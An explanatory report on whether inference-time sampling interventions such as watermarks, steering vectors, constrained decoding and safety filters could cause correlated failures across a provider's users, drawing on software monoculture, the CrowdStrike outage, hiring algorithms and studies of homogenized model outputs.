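# Whether inference-time sampling interventions cause correlated failures across deployed language model outputs

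## What is a sampling intervention, and when do failures count as correlated?

A sampling intervention is a change that a provider makes to how a trained language model chooses, shapes or releases its output while it is running. Text watermarks, for example, leave a statistical pattern in the wording that readers cannot see but anyone with the right key can detect. Steering vectors push the model's internal state in a fixed direction to make some behaviour more or less likely. Constrained decoding blocks every word that would break a required format, and safety filters stop certain prompts or answers. None of these four methods changes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced.

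When a provider serves one model to millions of people, a single intervention may act on every answer they receive, so a flaw in it could affect all of those answers at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies a broader form of this concern, with hiring and lending in mind. It uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Whether the concern applies to language models depends on where in the system an intervention acts.

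### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. At each step the network turns the text so far into a long list of internal numbers, its activations, and from these it computes one score per token, called a logit. A formula known as the softmax converts the scores into the next-token distribution, that is, a probability for every possible next token:

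P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

Here z(v) is the score of token v, the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the text so far is "The soup was" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "hot", "cold" and "purple", with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At T = 0.5 they are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and at T = 2 they are 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. Raising the temperature therefore shifts probability from "hot", the highest-scoring token, to less likely tokens such as "purple".

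Most samplers also exclude the least likely tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) uses a rough figure to explain why. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95, so the set is smaller when the model is more confident. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. In the example, top-k sampling with k = 2 removes "purple" and raises "hot" to 73.1% and "cold" to 26.9%.

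What remains is the random draw. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line of length one, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. If the random number is 0.80, the dart lands past the 0.731 that belongs to "hot". The system writes "cold", and the loop starts again with "The soup was cold". (Greedy decoding throws no dart and always takes the longest piece.)

Reshaping the next-token distribution and drawing a token from it are separate operations, and the difference matters a great deal for correlated failure. Two users of the same model get the same distribution only if the text so far and the sampler's settings are both the same. Even then, their tokens can differ because each draw uses a separate random number. If both draws also use the same random number, they produce the same token.

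One provider's users mostly send different prompts, but on several recent models they can no longer choose different sampler settings. On older models, developers could often set temperature, top-k and top-p. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now returns an error when a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets any of these to a non-default value, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that the same parameters can cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, locks the temperature of Kimi K2.6 and fixes its top-p at 0.95. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message stating that the model accepts only a temperature of 1.

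### Where the four interventions act

Steering acts earliest, because a steering vector changes the activations before the model computes any scores. The sampler then runs as usual on the resulting scores. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to control generation, therefore classifies steering as "latent space manipulation" and uses "decoding" only for procedures that turn the model's output distribution into text.

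Constrained decoding belongs to that second group. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists it beside greedy, top-k and top-p as a way of selecting the next token, and it uses the same arithmetic, removing some tokens and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. But a format rule can remove the most probable tokens, which top-k always keeps. If the format forbids "hot", the probability of "cold" rises to 73.1% and that of "purple" rises from 9.0% to 26.9%.

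Watermarks alter sampling in one of two ways. Some raise the scores of a set of tokens picked by a secret key, which changes the distribution. Others leave the distribution alone and replace the random number generator's output with a number calculated from the secret key and the last few tokens. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a watermark from Meta, calls a method of the second kind distortion-free if each token keeps exactly its original probability when averaged over keys. Anthropic chose the second kind, and its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that the watermark changes only the source of the randomness.

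Safety filters operate outside the sampling loop. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, runs classifiers on requests. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that a declined request returns a refusal, and the developer can then route the request to another model. The refusal can arrive before any output or in the middle of an answer, but the classifier does not change the next-token distribution in either case.

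Strictly speaking, only constrained decoding and watermarking change the sampling. The term "sampling intervention" also covers steering and filters here because a provider can add any of the four to a finished model and quickly apply it to every customer, which makes a shared flaw possible.

### Alike, wrong, and wrong together

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of outputs, and it can happen without any errors. If everyone who asks for a name for a grey cat gets "Smokey", the answers are identical but none is wrong.

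A higher error rate does not by itself make failures correlated. Raising the temperature makes the sampler draw tokens from the tail more often, so answers differ more from one another and a larger share contain errors. But for any given prompt, each error comes from a separate random draw, so one user's error doesn't change the next user's chance of getting one.

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than independent failures with the same average rate would. A sampler that works perfectly for 364 days and garbles every answer on the 365th has the same yearly error rate as one that garbles one answer in 365 at random. The first sampler's errors are correlated because they all fall on the same day, even if the garbled answers do not resemble each other. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) describes a similar failure on February 20, 2024, when a bug in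 the step that selects tokens made ChatGPT produce nonsense.

In practice the three often occur together. If all users who ask a question get the same wrong answer, homogenization has spread the failure to all of them at once, but someone still has to show that the answer was wrong.

The usual measure is the failure correlation ρ between the events "output i fails" and "output j fails". If each output fails with probability p, both fail with probability p² + ρp(1−p). *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) instead divides the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate that independent failures would give. A ratio of one means no excess. For a given positive ρ, the ratio is larger when failures are rarer. With ρ = 0.01, the ratio for a pair is about 11 when p is 0.001 and only 1.09 when p is 0.1, so a report of either measure should also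 give p.

### What a small correlation does to a large number of outputs

Score each output 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The variance of the total over N outputs is the sum of N individual variances, p(1−p) each, plus a covariance of ρp(1−p) for each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs:

Variance of the number of failures = N p(1−p) [1 + (N−1)ρ]

If a provider returns a million answers a day and one in a thousand fails on average, the expected number of failures is 1,000 a day, whatever the value of ρ. But how much that number varies from day to day does depend on ρ.

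| ρ | Chance that a second output fails, given that a first has failed | Standard deviation of the daily total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | about 32 |
| 0.000001 | 0.10% | about 45 |
| 0.0001 | 0.11% | about 318 |
| 0.01 | 1.10% | about 3,160 |

If failures are independent, between 900 and 1,100 outputs fail on nearly every day. With ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation is three times the mean. This can happen if, for example, the million outputs are split into 100 blocks of 10,000, and each block fails or succeeds as a unit, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. Nothing fails on nine days in ten, and 10,000 outputs fail together on nearly all the others.

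The formula determines the spread of the number of failures but not the shape of its distribution. If the whole system's failure rate instead varies from day to day, following a beta distribution (a standard curve for random proportions) with the same mean and the same ρ, about 40% of days have no failures and roughly one in forty has more than 10,000. An operator would want to know which case applies but can't tell from ρ alone.

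In the second row, a correlation of one in a million doubles the variance at this scale. In a laboratory experiment with 5,000 outputs, a respectable size, the same correlation would raise the variance by only 0.5%. An experiment that finds no correlation therefore doesn't rule out one large enough to matter in deployment.

### Whose outputs, and compared with what

The ρ in the formula is an average over pairs, so it depends on which pairs go in. Three scopes need separate treatment.

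One is repeated samples for a single user, as when someone asks for five drafts or a program asks the same question five times and takes the majority answer. These outputs share the prompt and everything else, and a correlation among them defeats the purpose of asking again. It may matter little to anyone else. Suppose 200,000 users each draw five answers, and each user's five fail or succeed together, independently of other users' answers. Then ρ is 1 within a user but averages 0.000004 over all pairs of the million outputs, and the standard deviation of the total number of failures rises from about 32 to about 71.

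The next scope is the users of one provider. They share the weights, the filters, usually the sampler's settings and possibly a watermark key, but mostly send different prompts. The original worry was about this scope, and a small ρ is most harmful here.

Users of different providers share less. Anthropic's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, but Anthropic notes that another company's AI would have a different key. A weakness in the design could therefore recur at both companies, but a leaked key or a bug in one company's own code would not. Bommasani and colleagues' component-sharing hypothesis is that systems with common parts will more often fail the same people. How far this holds for a shared method, as opposed to shared training data or a shared model, has to be tested case by case.

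Failures are somewhat correlated at every scope even without an intervention, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model never fails on half of all questions and fails 2% of the time on the other half. Two users who send the same question each face a 1% failure rate overall, but both get a failure 0.02% of the time, twice what independence predicts. This gives ρ ≈ 0.01, the figure in the bottom row of the table, even though there is no bug or watermark and the two responses are sampled independently.

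*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much measured correlation depends on the baseline used to define independence. A common baseline treats two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ as independent if they are both right or both wrong at the chance rate, p₁p₂ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂). For two models that are each right 90% of the time, that rate is 82%. Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline and applied it to 72 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Much of the apparent excess correlation shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative. When they fitted the same baseline to OpenAI's models alone, the correlation among those models fell to noise, because without other models for comparison, the fit attributed their shared mistakes to question difficulty. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any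 pattern of agreement.

The sensible baseline for an intervention is the same model, on the same prompts, with the intervention switched off. Question difficulty is then the same in both conditions and doesn't need to be estimated. The difference in correlation between the two conditions is what the intervention adds to the correlation the shared model already produces. Any change in the error rate p should be reported separately, since an intervention that doubles p but leaves the correlation ρ unchanged does a different kind of harm. The choice of prompts still matters, as Jo and colleagues would argue, because a format rule or a filter may have no effect on some requests and a large effect on others.

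Outsiders can rarely run this comparison on a commercial model, because only the provider can turn the intervention on or off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a near exception. According to Anthropic's release notes, its text might not carry the watermark if a request sets a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. But a researcher who changed these settings to avoid the watermark would also be changing the sampler.

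## What does monoculture in software and automated decisions show about shared flaws?

Software engineers debated shared flaws long before the public could use language models. They called the problem monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. In computing, the equivalent of the crop is a component that many people rely on, such as an operating system.

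### One operating system for nearly everyone

The best-known case against software monoculture is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), in which seven computer security specialists argued that Microsoft Windows endangered society because almost everyone ran it. In 2002, Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States.

The argument starts with worms, programs that copy themselves between computers over a network by exploiting flaws in the software. A worm may need a different flaw for each computer if neighbouring computers run different software, but if they all run Windows, one flaw is enough and the infection can cascade.

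Engineers often protect a service by duplicating it, as a hospital does with a backup generator. This works when machines fail independently, but a worm that exploits a flaw in one computer can take down every other computer with the same flaw. Only diversity among the machines protects against such correlated failures.

Two worms from the early 2000s served as evidence. Nimda could enter a computer through any of five separate flaws. Slammer exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier, but many owners had not installed the patch. Microsoft was issuing a patch about every six days in 2003. Ordinary users could not keep up, and operators of critical systems hesitated to install patches that could introduce new faults. Slammer's spread therefore depended on slow patching as well as on identical software.

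Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should make up more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry. The evidence for such a rule was thin. Nimda and Slammer show that a worm can spread through a Windows network, but their report does not compare this with a similar network of mixed systems. Its estimate that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors is based on the size of the code rather than a count of flaws.

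Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later listed three weaknesses in the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010). First, computers that run the same system already differ from one another. Second, adding another system costs money and requires expertise, and one system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less skilled people. Third, two systems provide very little diversity, whereas potatoes have hundreds of varieties. The variance formula for correlated failures supports this last point. If a population that fails as a unit splits into two equal halves that fail independently, the standard deviation of the number of failures falls by only 29%. Reducing it by 90% would take a hundred such groups.

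### Which attacks diversity stops

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, replied that the usual view of monoculture "oversimplifies and misleads". (Fred Schneider, of Cornell University, is not the Schneier of the 2003 report.) Their paper grew out of a workshop they held for the US Air Force, which wanted nearly the same software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), distinguishes three kinds of attack.

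Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how a machine is set up. Uniformity helps prevent these mistakes, because a few experts can build one careful configuration and lock it. In a mixed fleet, each machine has its own settings, and somebody will get some of them wrong. A single platform is also easier to administer and patch.

Technology attacks exploit programming or design errors in the software itself. Uniformity makes these worse, for the reason Geer and colleagues gave.

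Trust attacks start from one compromised machine and exploit the trust that other machines on its network place in it. Using a mix of software platforms makes these attacks easier. Suppose each platform has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. An attacker then has a 10% chance of getting into a network that uses one platform. If a network uses five platforms whose flaws are independent, the chance that all five are vulnerable is 0.001%, but the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 41%. If one compromised machine opens up the rest of the network, the diverse network is about four times as likely to be fully compromised.

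Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with the monoculture because they believed configuration attacks were the most common kind. They had no data on how common each kind was, and thought the National Security Agency probably did. They also expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once the easy targets were gone, so they advised combining the monoculture with diversity that software adds automatically.

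Buying from several suppliers doesn't remove every shared flaw either. The workshop report treats a successful standard as a monoculture, since every product that implements it inherits the mistakes in its design. The Google DeepMind and Anthropic watermarks are an example, because they share a design.

### Diversity without a second product

Address-space randomisation is the main example of automatic diversity. An attacker who exploits a memory error usually needs to know where certain code or data sits in memory. If every copy of a program has the same layout, the attacker can work out the address once and use it everywhere. With randomisation, the system picks new locations when it loads the program. The program still does the same job, but an attack aimed at a fixed address misses its target and usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it.

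Microsoft announced in March 2006 that it would build this kind of diversity into Windows Vista. Geer felt "total vindication", according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Birman and Schneider urged the Air Force to move quickly from Windows XP to Vista because of this diversity.

The protection is only probabilistic, though, and turning a break-in into a crash does little for an air force that needs its computers to keep running. It also depends on a secret. *N-Variant Systems* reports that researchers have defeated several such schemes remotely, and that the secret can also leak through insiders or weak random numbers. Randomisation also doesn't remove flaws in a program's design, which every copy shares.

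Ordinary sampling gives a language model something similar through separate random draws, but these draws do not correct a next-token distribution that an intervention has distorted.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A faulty update, not an attack, caused the outage of July 19, 2024. CrowdStrike, a security company, makes Falcon, a program whose sensor watches a computer for signs of intrusion. The company sends its sensors new detection rules several times a day, as configuration data rather than new code. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the company released a rule file at 04:09 UTC that made Windows computers crash, and corrected it 78 minutes later.

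CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule the company introduced in February 2024. The rule type had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. This did no harm until July because every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. One of the July rules required a specific match in that field. The sensor tried to read the twenty-first entry in a list of 20, read past the end of the list and crashed the operating system.

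Several layers of testing missed the fault, largely because they had the same blind spot:

- The company ran 12 automated test cases, and all of them used a wildcard in the last field.
- A stress test used a rule that matched any possible value.
- The program that checks new rules assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
- Earlier rules of the same type had worked on customers' machines.

A staged release might still have limited the damage, but CrowdStrike did not try the file on a small group of customers first.

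TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported Microsoft's estimate that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the update halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. A component with a market share far below 50% can cause widespread harm if enough important organisations depend on it.

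Recovery took much longer than the 78 minutes. Falcon loads early in start-up to catch malicious software, so affected machines crashed again each time they restarted. Foley (2024), in *Four lessons Microsoft customers can learn from the CrowdStrike meltdown*, expected the clean-up to last weeks or months. By CrowdStrike's count, about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by July 29.

A worm has to break into each computer, and a network can slow it by filtering traffic, but CrowdStrike's file arrived through a channel that the computers trusted. Randomising memory addresses could not make up for the missing value, because the list had only 20 entries wherever it was stored. The bug was of no use to an attacker, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). Prompt updating would have protected people from Slammer, but it exposed them to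 CrowdStrike's file, and a machine that was switched off during those 78 minutes escaped. Linux and Mac computers also escaped because they do not use the file, so an organisation with a mixture of systems kept some of them running.

CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and lets customers choose when to take new rules. Both measures add diversity in timing, though everyone eventually gets the same file.

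### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions

Something broke in all these cases, but Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it works as intended. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. The evaluators make independent mistakes, but firms that choose the algorithm get the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Social welfare is the total value of the people hired.

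A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. A human evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 80% of the time and mistakenly ranks them last the other 20%. The algorithm makes the same mistake only 10% of the time. Each firm then has the following chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| This firm's choice | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
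|---|---|---|
| Human | 48% | 44% |
| Algorithm | 54% | 45% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. The outstanding candidate then goes unhired 10% of the time. If both firms had kept their human evaluators, this would happen only when both evaluators made the mistake, which is 4% of the time. The algorithm makes half as many errors as a human evaluator, but the candidate goes unhired more often because each error affects both firms.

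Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm produces this result if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

The calculated losses are modest. In one case with three candidates, welfare falls by about 4%. In another with three firms, each firm's expected gain falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of rankings, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With 15 candidates and a certain kind of random error, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

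The 2021 paper left open how large the loss could get. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) has since bounded it. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon, who wrote the earlier paper.) If no candidate has a negative value, and each ranking is at least as likely to order any two candidates correctly as incorrectly, firms that act in their own interest achieve at least half the welfare of the best possible choice of rankings. Within the model, this rules out a near-total loss but still allows a large one.

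For a language model user, the nearest equivalent is asking a second assistant. This helps only if the second is likely to be right when the first is wrong, so a slightly less accurate assistant that makes different mistakes may be more useful than another copy of the better one.

### When every system fails the same person

Outcome homogenization means that a person or group gets a bad result from every system they deal with. It is different from generative monoculture, in which a model's outputs are less varied than its training data. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) lists the two separately.

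Suppose ten excellent candidates apply to three companies, and each company wrongly rejects two of them, a 20% error rate. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no offers. If no one is rejected twice, every candidate still gets at least two. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives this example, then looks for the pattern in commercial products. It compares three companies' systems on each of three tasks: recognising spoken commands, emotions in faces and the sentiment of written reviews. The suppliers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu.

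The data came from an audit that ran from 2020 to 2022. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) reports that the audit had 1.7 million data points, while the 11 datasets in the analysis contain about 522,000 separate inputs. In this study, a "person" is a recording, a photograph or a review. The share of inputs on which all three systems failed ranged from 0.2% to 18.1%, depending on the dataset. For the four datasets below, multiplying the three systems' error rates gives the share of inputs on which all three would fail if their errors were independent.

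| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPW (faces) | 27.2%, 34.8%, 37.8% | 18.1% | 3.6% | about 5 |
| DIGIT (spoken digits) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | about 5 |
| YELP (reviews) | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% | about 9 |
| FLUENT (spoken commands) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | about 260 |

In all 11 datasets, joint failures were more common than they would be if the systems failed independently. The joint failure rate was often about half the error rate of the most accurate system, so when that system failed on an input, both of the others also failed about half the time.

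Improving one product did little for the inputs that its competitors also got wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's sentiment system became more accurate on a set of Chinese reviews, but it corrected 78 errors that both competitors also made and introduced 78 new ones of the same kind. Across all the improvements in the audit, inputs that the other two systems got wrong made up 27% of the possible gains but only 10% of the actual gains.

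The audit does not show why the failures coincide. Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared training data or components were responsible, because the suppliers do not disclose them. Some inputs are also harder than others. For difficulty alone to produce the observed pattern, about a quarter of the inputs would have to be roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average. Toups and colleagues call such values "quite extreme", but for systems with low error rates, this split would make joint failures about 11 times as common as they would be if failures were independent. Human experts' results also overlap, and on 656 images of skin lesions, the results of two dermatologists coincided even more than those of two diagnostic models.

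Toups and colleagues chose independence as their baseline because which cases count as hard depends on who is judging. Jo and colleagues recommend checking whether a finding of monoculture holds under several baselines, and add that nobody has yet developed a suitable baseline for free-form text.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for all ten. If each application had independently faced the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would be about 0.016%, though differences in applicants' ability and in how selective their chosen positions were may explain part of the gap. In an earlier experiment that sent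 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, the outcomes were close to what independent decisions would produce.

Some of the overlap came from shared models and reused data. Forty-two of the vendor's models screened applicants for more than one company, and pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days. In a simulation, every applicant would have passed at least one of the vendor's models. But to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, applicants would have had to submit 25 applications, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

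Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm affects who goes without one, but not how many people do. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model.) They take the loss of independent information more seriously, but suggest that firms could recover it by combining several algorithms into one. Their point about jobs does not apply to language models, because one user getting a wrong answer doesn't leave a right one for somebody else.

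### Four conditions for harm, and which may apply to sampling interventions

The software failures had four conditions in common: many people relied on the same component, the same trigger set off its flaw, the trigger reached them at about the same time, and repair was slow. The hiring cases may not meet the last two. The same model may screen an applicant several times over many months, so exposure need not be simultaneous, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's theoretical model has no defect to repair.

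Sampling interventions often meet the first condition. One provider's customers may share a watermark, a steering vector or a safety filter. With constrained decoding, the shared component may be the format, the software that enforces it, or both.

Customers are also likely to be exposed to a flawed intervention at the same time, because a provider can change it on its own servers. Computers that happened to be switched off during the faulty CrowdStrike update escaped it, but a model provider's customers have no equivalent protection. A staged release would limit simultaneous exposure, as it would have for CrowdStrike.

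A shared trigger is harder to establish, because users mostly send different prompts. A bug in the code that selects tokens could affect any request, and a steering vector acts on every prompt it is applied to, though perhaps not equally. A mistaken filter rule affects only the requests that match it. Some watermarks repeat a random number only when both the key and the last few tokens match. Researchers would have to measure how often that happens across millions of conversations.

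Slow repair is the least likely of the four when one company runs the model, because the company can switch off a faulty filter without visiting customers' computers. Organisations that run their own models and decoding software would have to update them separately, as Slammer's victims did. A provider also has to notice the flaw before it can act. A small distortion spread over millions of plausible answers is harder to notice than a crashing computer, so it could last much longer than 78 minutes.

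## How alike are model outputs before any intervention is added?

People who send the same request to the same language model often get similar answers, even when the provider has added no watermark, steering vector, format rule or filter. Their answers are sampled from the same next-token distributions, and if these make one answer much more likely than the others, most people will receive that answer. An intervention can increase or decrease this similarity, so judging its effect requires knowing how similar the answers were without it.

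### Similar answers from 25 models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested 25 models on 100 open-ended prompts (ones with many acceptable answers) taken from real conversations with a chatbot. One prompt was about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Each model answered every prompt 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

To compare two answers, the researchers ran each through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have almost nothing in common.

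In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated prompts typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers. When Jiang and colleagues selected the 50 most similar answers to a prompt, these came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would have come from one model.

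The study's main example is a request for a metaphor about time. It describes the answers as forming two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Neither metaphor is an error, so the study measures homogenization rather than correlated failure.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, partly with answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They object to the comparison with unrelated prompts. Two answers to the same prompt share a subject, a language and often a length, so they will score far above 0.2 whatever ideas they express. A fairer comparison uses answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one that likens time to a river and one that likens it to a thief.

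Schaeffer and colleagues found pairs of answers with different ideas in two ways. First, they sorted the embeddings into clusters and paired answers from different clusters. Second, they had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label the main idea in each answer. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second.

| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
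|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, by Claude Fable 5's labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, by clusters of embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, from Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61.2% |

The bottom row comes from a test with min-p sampling, but the figures for ordinary sampling were at least as high. These pairs pass 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the similarity is real. Still, a high score is weak evidence about any particular pair. When a pair that shares an idea is compared with one that doesn't, the pair that shares an idea scores higher only about 73% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

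Counting the ideas in the answers shows more clearly how alike they are. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% mentioned a weaver. These shares overlap because some answers offered several metaphors. Of 2,150 answers from the earlier study, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. The models therefore have one dominant answer and many rare ones, rather than two main groups. If two users each ask one of the 15 models at random, both will get a river about 65% of the time.

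Answers about time were unusually uniform. In a smaller sample covering 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time but only 23% of those about nature. Similarity therefore varies greatly between prompts, which a single average does not show. Average similarity has not fallen with newer models. Across the 12 topics, the similarity among one model's answers was 0.805.

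Neither study has a human baseline, so neither shows that models' answers are less varied than those of the people whose writing they might replace. People might also give similar answers, since the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time and most English speakers would complete "as busy as a" with the same word. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some answers from crowdworkers but excluded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Judging an intervention doesn't require a human baseline, because the comparison is with the same model without the intervention.

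### Min-p and the case for retraining

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a different sampler, min-p, would produce more variety. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. In the earlier soup example, a fraction of 0.2 puts the cut-off at 13.3%, a fifth of the probability of "hot", so min-p drops "purple", which has 9.0%. On its own, min-p therefore removes options. Its developers presented it as a way to keep text coherent at high temperatures.

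It slightly reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level".

That conclusion goes well beyond what the test showed. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that one sampler's failure is weak evidence about other samplers and no evidence about other kinds of intervention. Jiang and colleagues also did not show that any change in training would work better. Min-p was a poor candidate for the test because Schaeffer and two co-authors had earlier reanalysed the human ratings that its developers collected, and found no advantage in diversity over ordinary samplers.

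### Rewording the prompt

Schaeffer and colleagues then changed the prompt while keeping the sampler the same. They wrote five new versions of the request for a metaphor. One told the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés and is known for startling imagery. Another told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. All 15 models answered every version for all 12 topics.

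Variety, as measured by embeddings, rose sharply with the poet instruction. One of the measures, effective rank, estimates how many independent directions a set of embeddings spreads across. It rose from 17.4 to 28.9 for a single model's answers and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all the models' answers together. The answers became about a quarter shorter, so extra length can't explain the increase.

It is less clear whether the answers contained more ideas. Claude Fable 5 again labelled a sample of the answers. Among those it could assign to a recurring idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to 34%. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The share of answers that fitted no recurring idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of these may contain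 new ideas that came up only once or twice, and others may express familiar ideas in odd wording. The test could not distinguish the two, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not assess whether the metaphors were good.

Even so, the experiment shows that outputs can become measurably more varied without retraining. The unusual metaphors already had some probability, and a few extra words in the prompt raised it. A provider could add those words to every customer's request. Interventions at inference can therefore reduce homogenization, although some, possibly including certain watermarks, may increase it.

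However, an instruction that every customer shares is itself a common component. By one measure, four of the five versions brought the different models' typical answers slightly closer together, though other measures showed a modest spread. A model that avoids the river image may vary its own answers more and still produce the same few startling images as its competitors.

### Training compared with sampler settings

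Older evidence suggests that training affects variety more than the sampler's settings do. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) had several models write up to ten reviews of each of 742 books. A classifier marked each review as positive (1) or negative (0), and the researchers counted the books whose average score was above 0.95, which in practice means every review was positive.

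| Who wrote the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People, on the website Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, after pretraining only | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, which is Llama 2 fine-tuned on example answers | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, also trained to produce answers that people prefer | 82.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat, told to write as a particular person | 58.1% |

The pretrained model was nearly as varied as the human reviewers, and most of the narrowing came after pretraining. Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat learned from different data as well as by different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. But the gap between the pretrained and the chat model, 76 percentage points, is about three times the effect of the prompt. The prompt hardly changed GPT-4's reviews, which were uniformly positive for every book with the plain request and for 97.6% of books when it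 wrote as a particular person.

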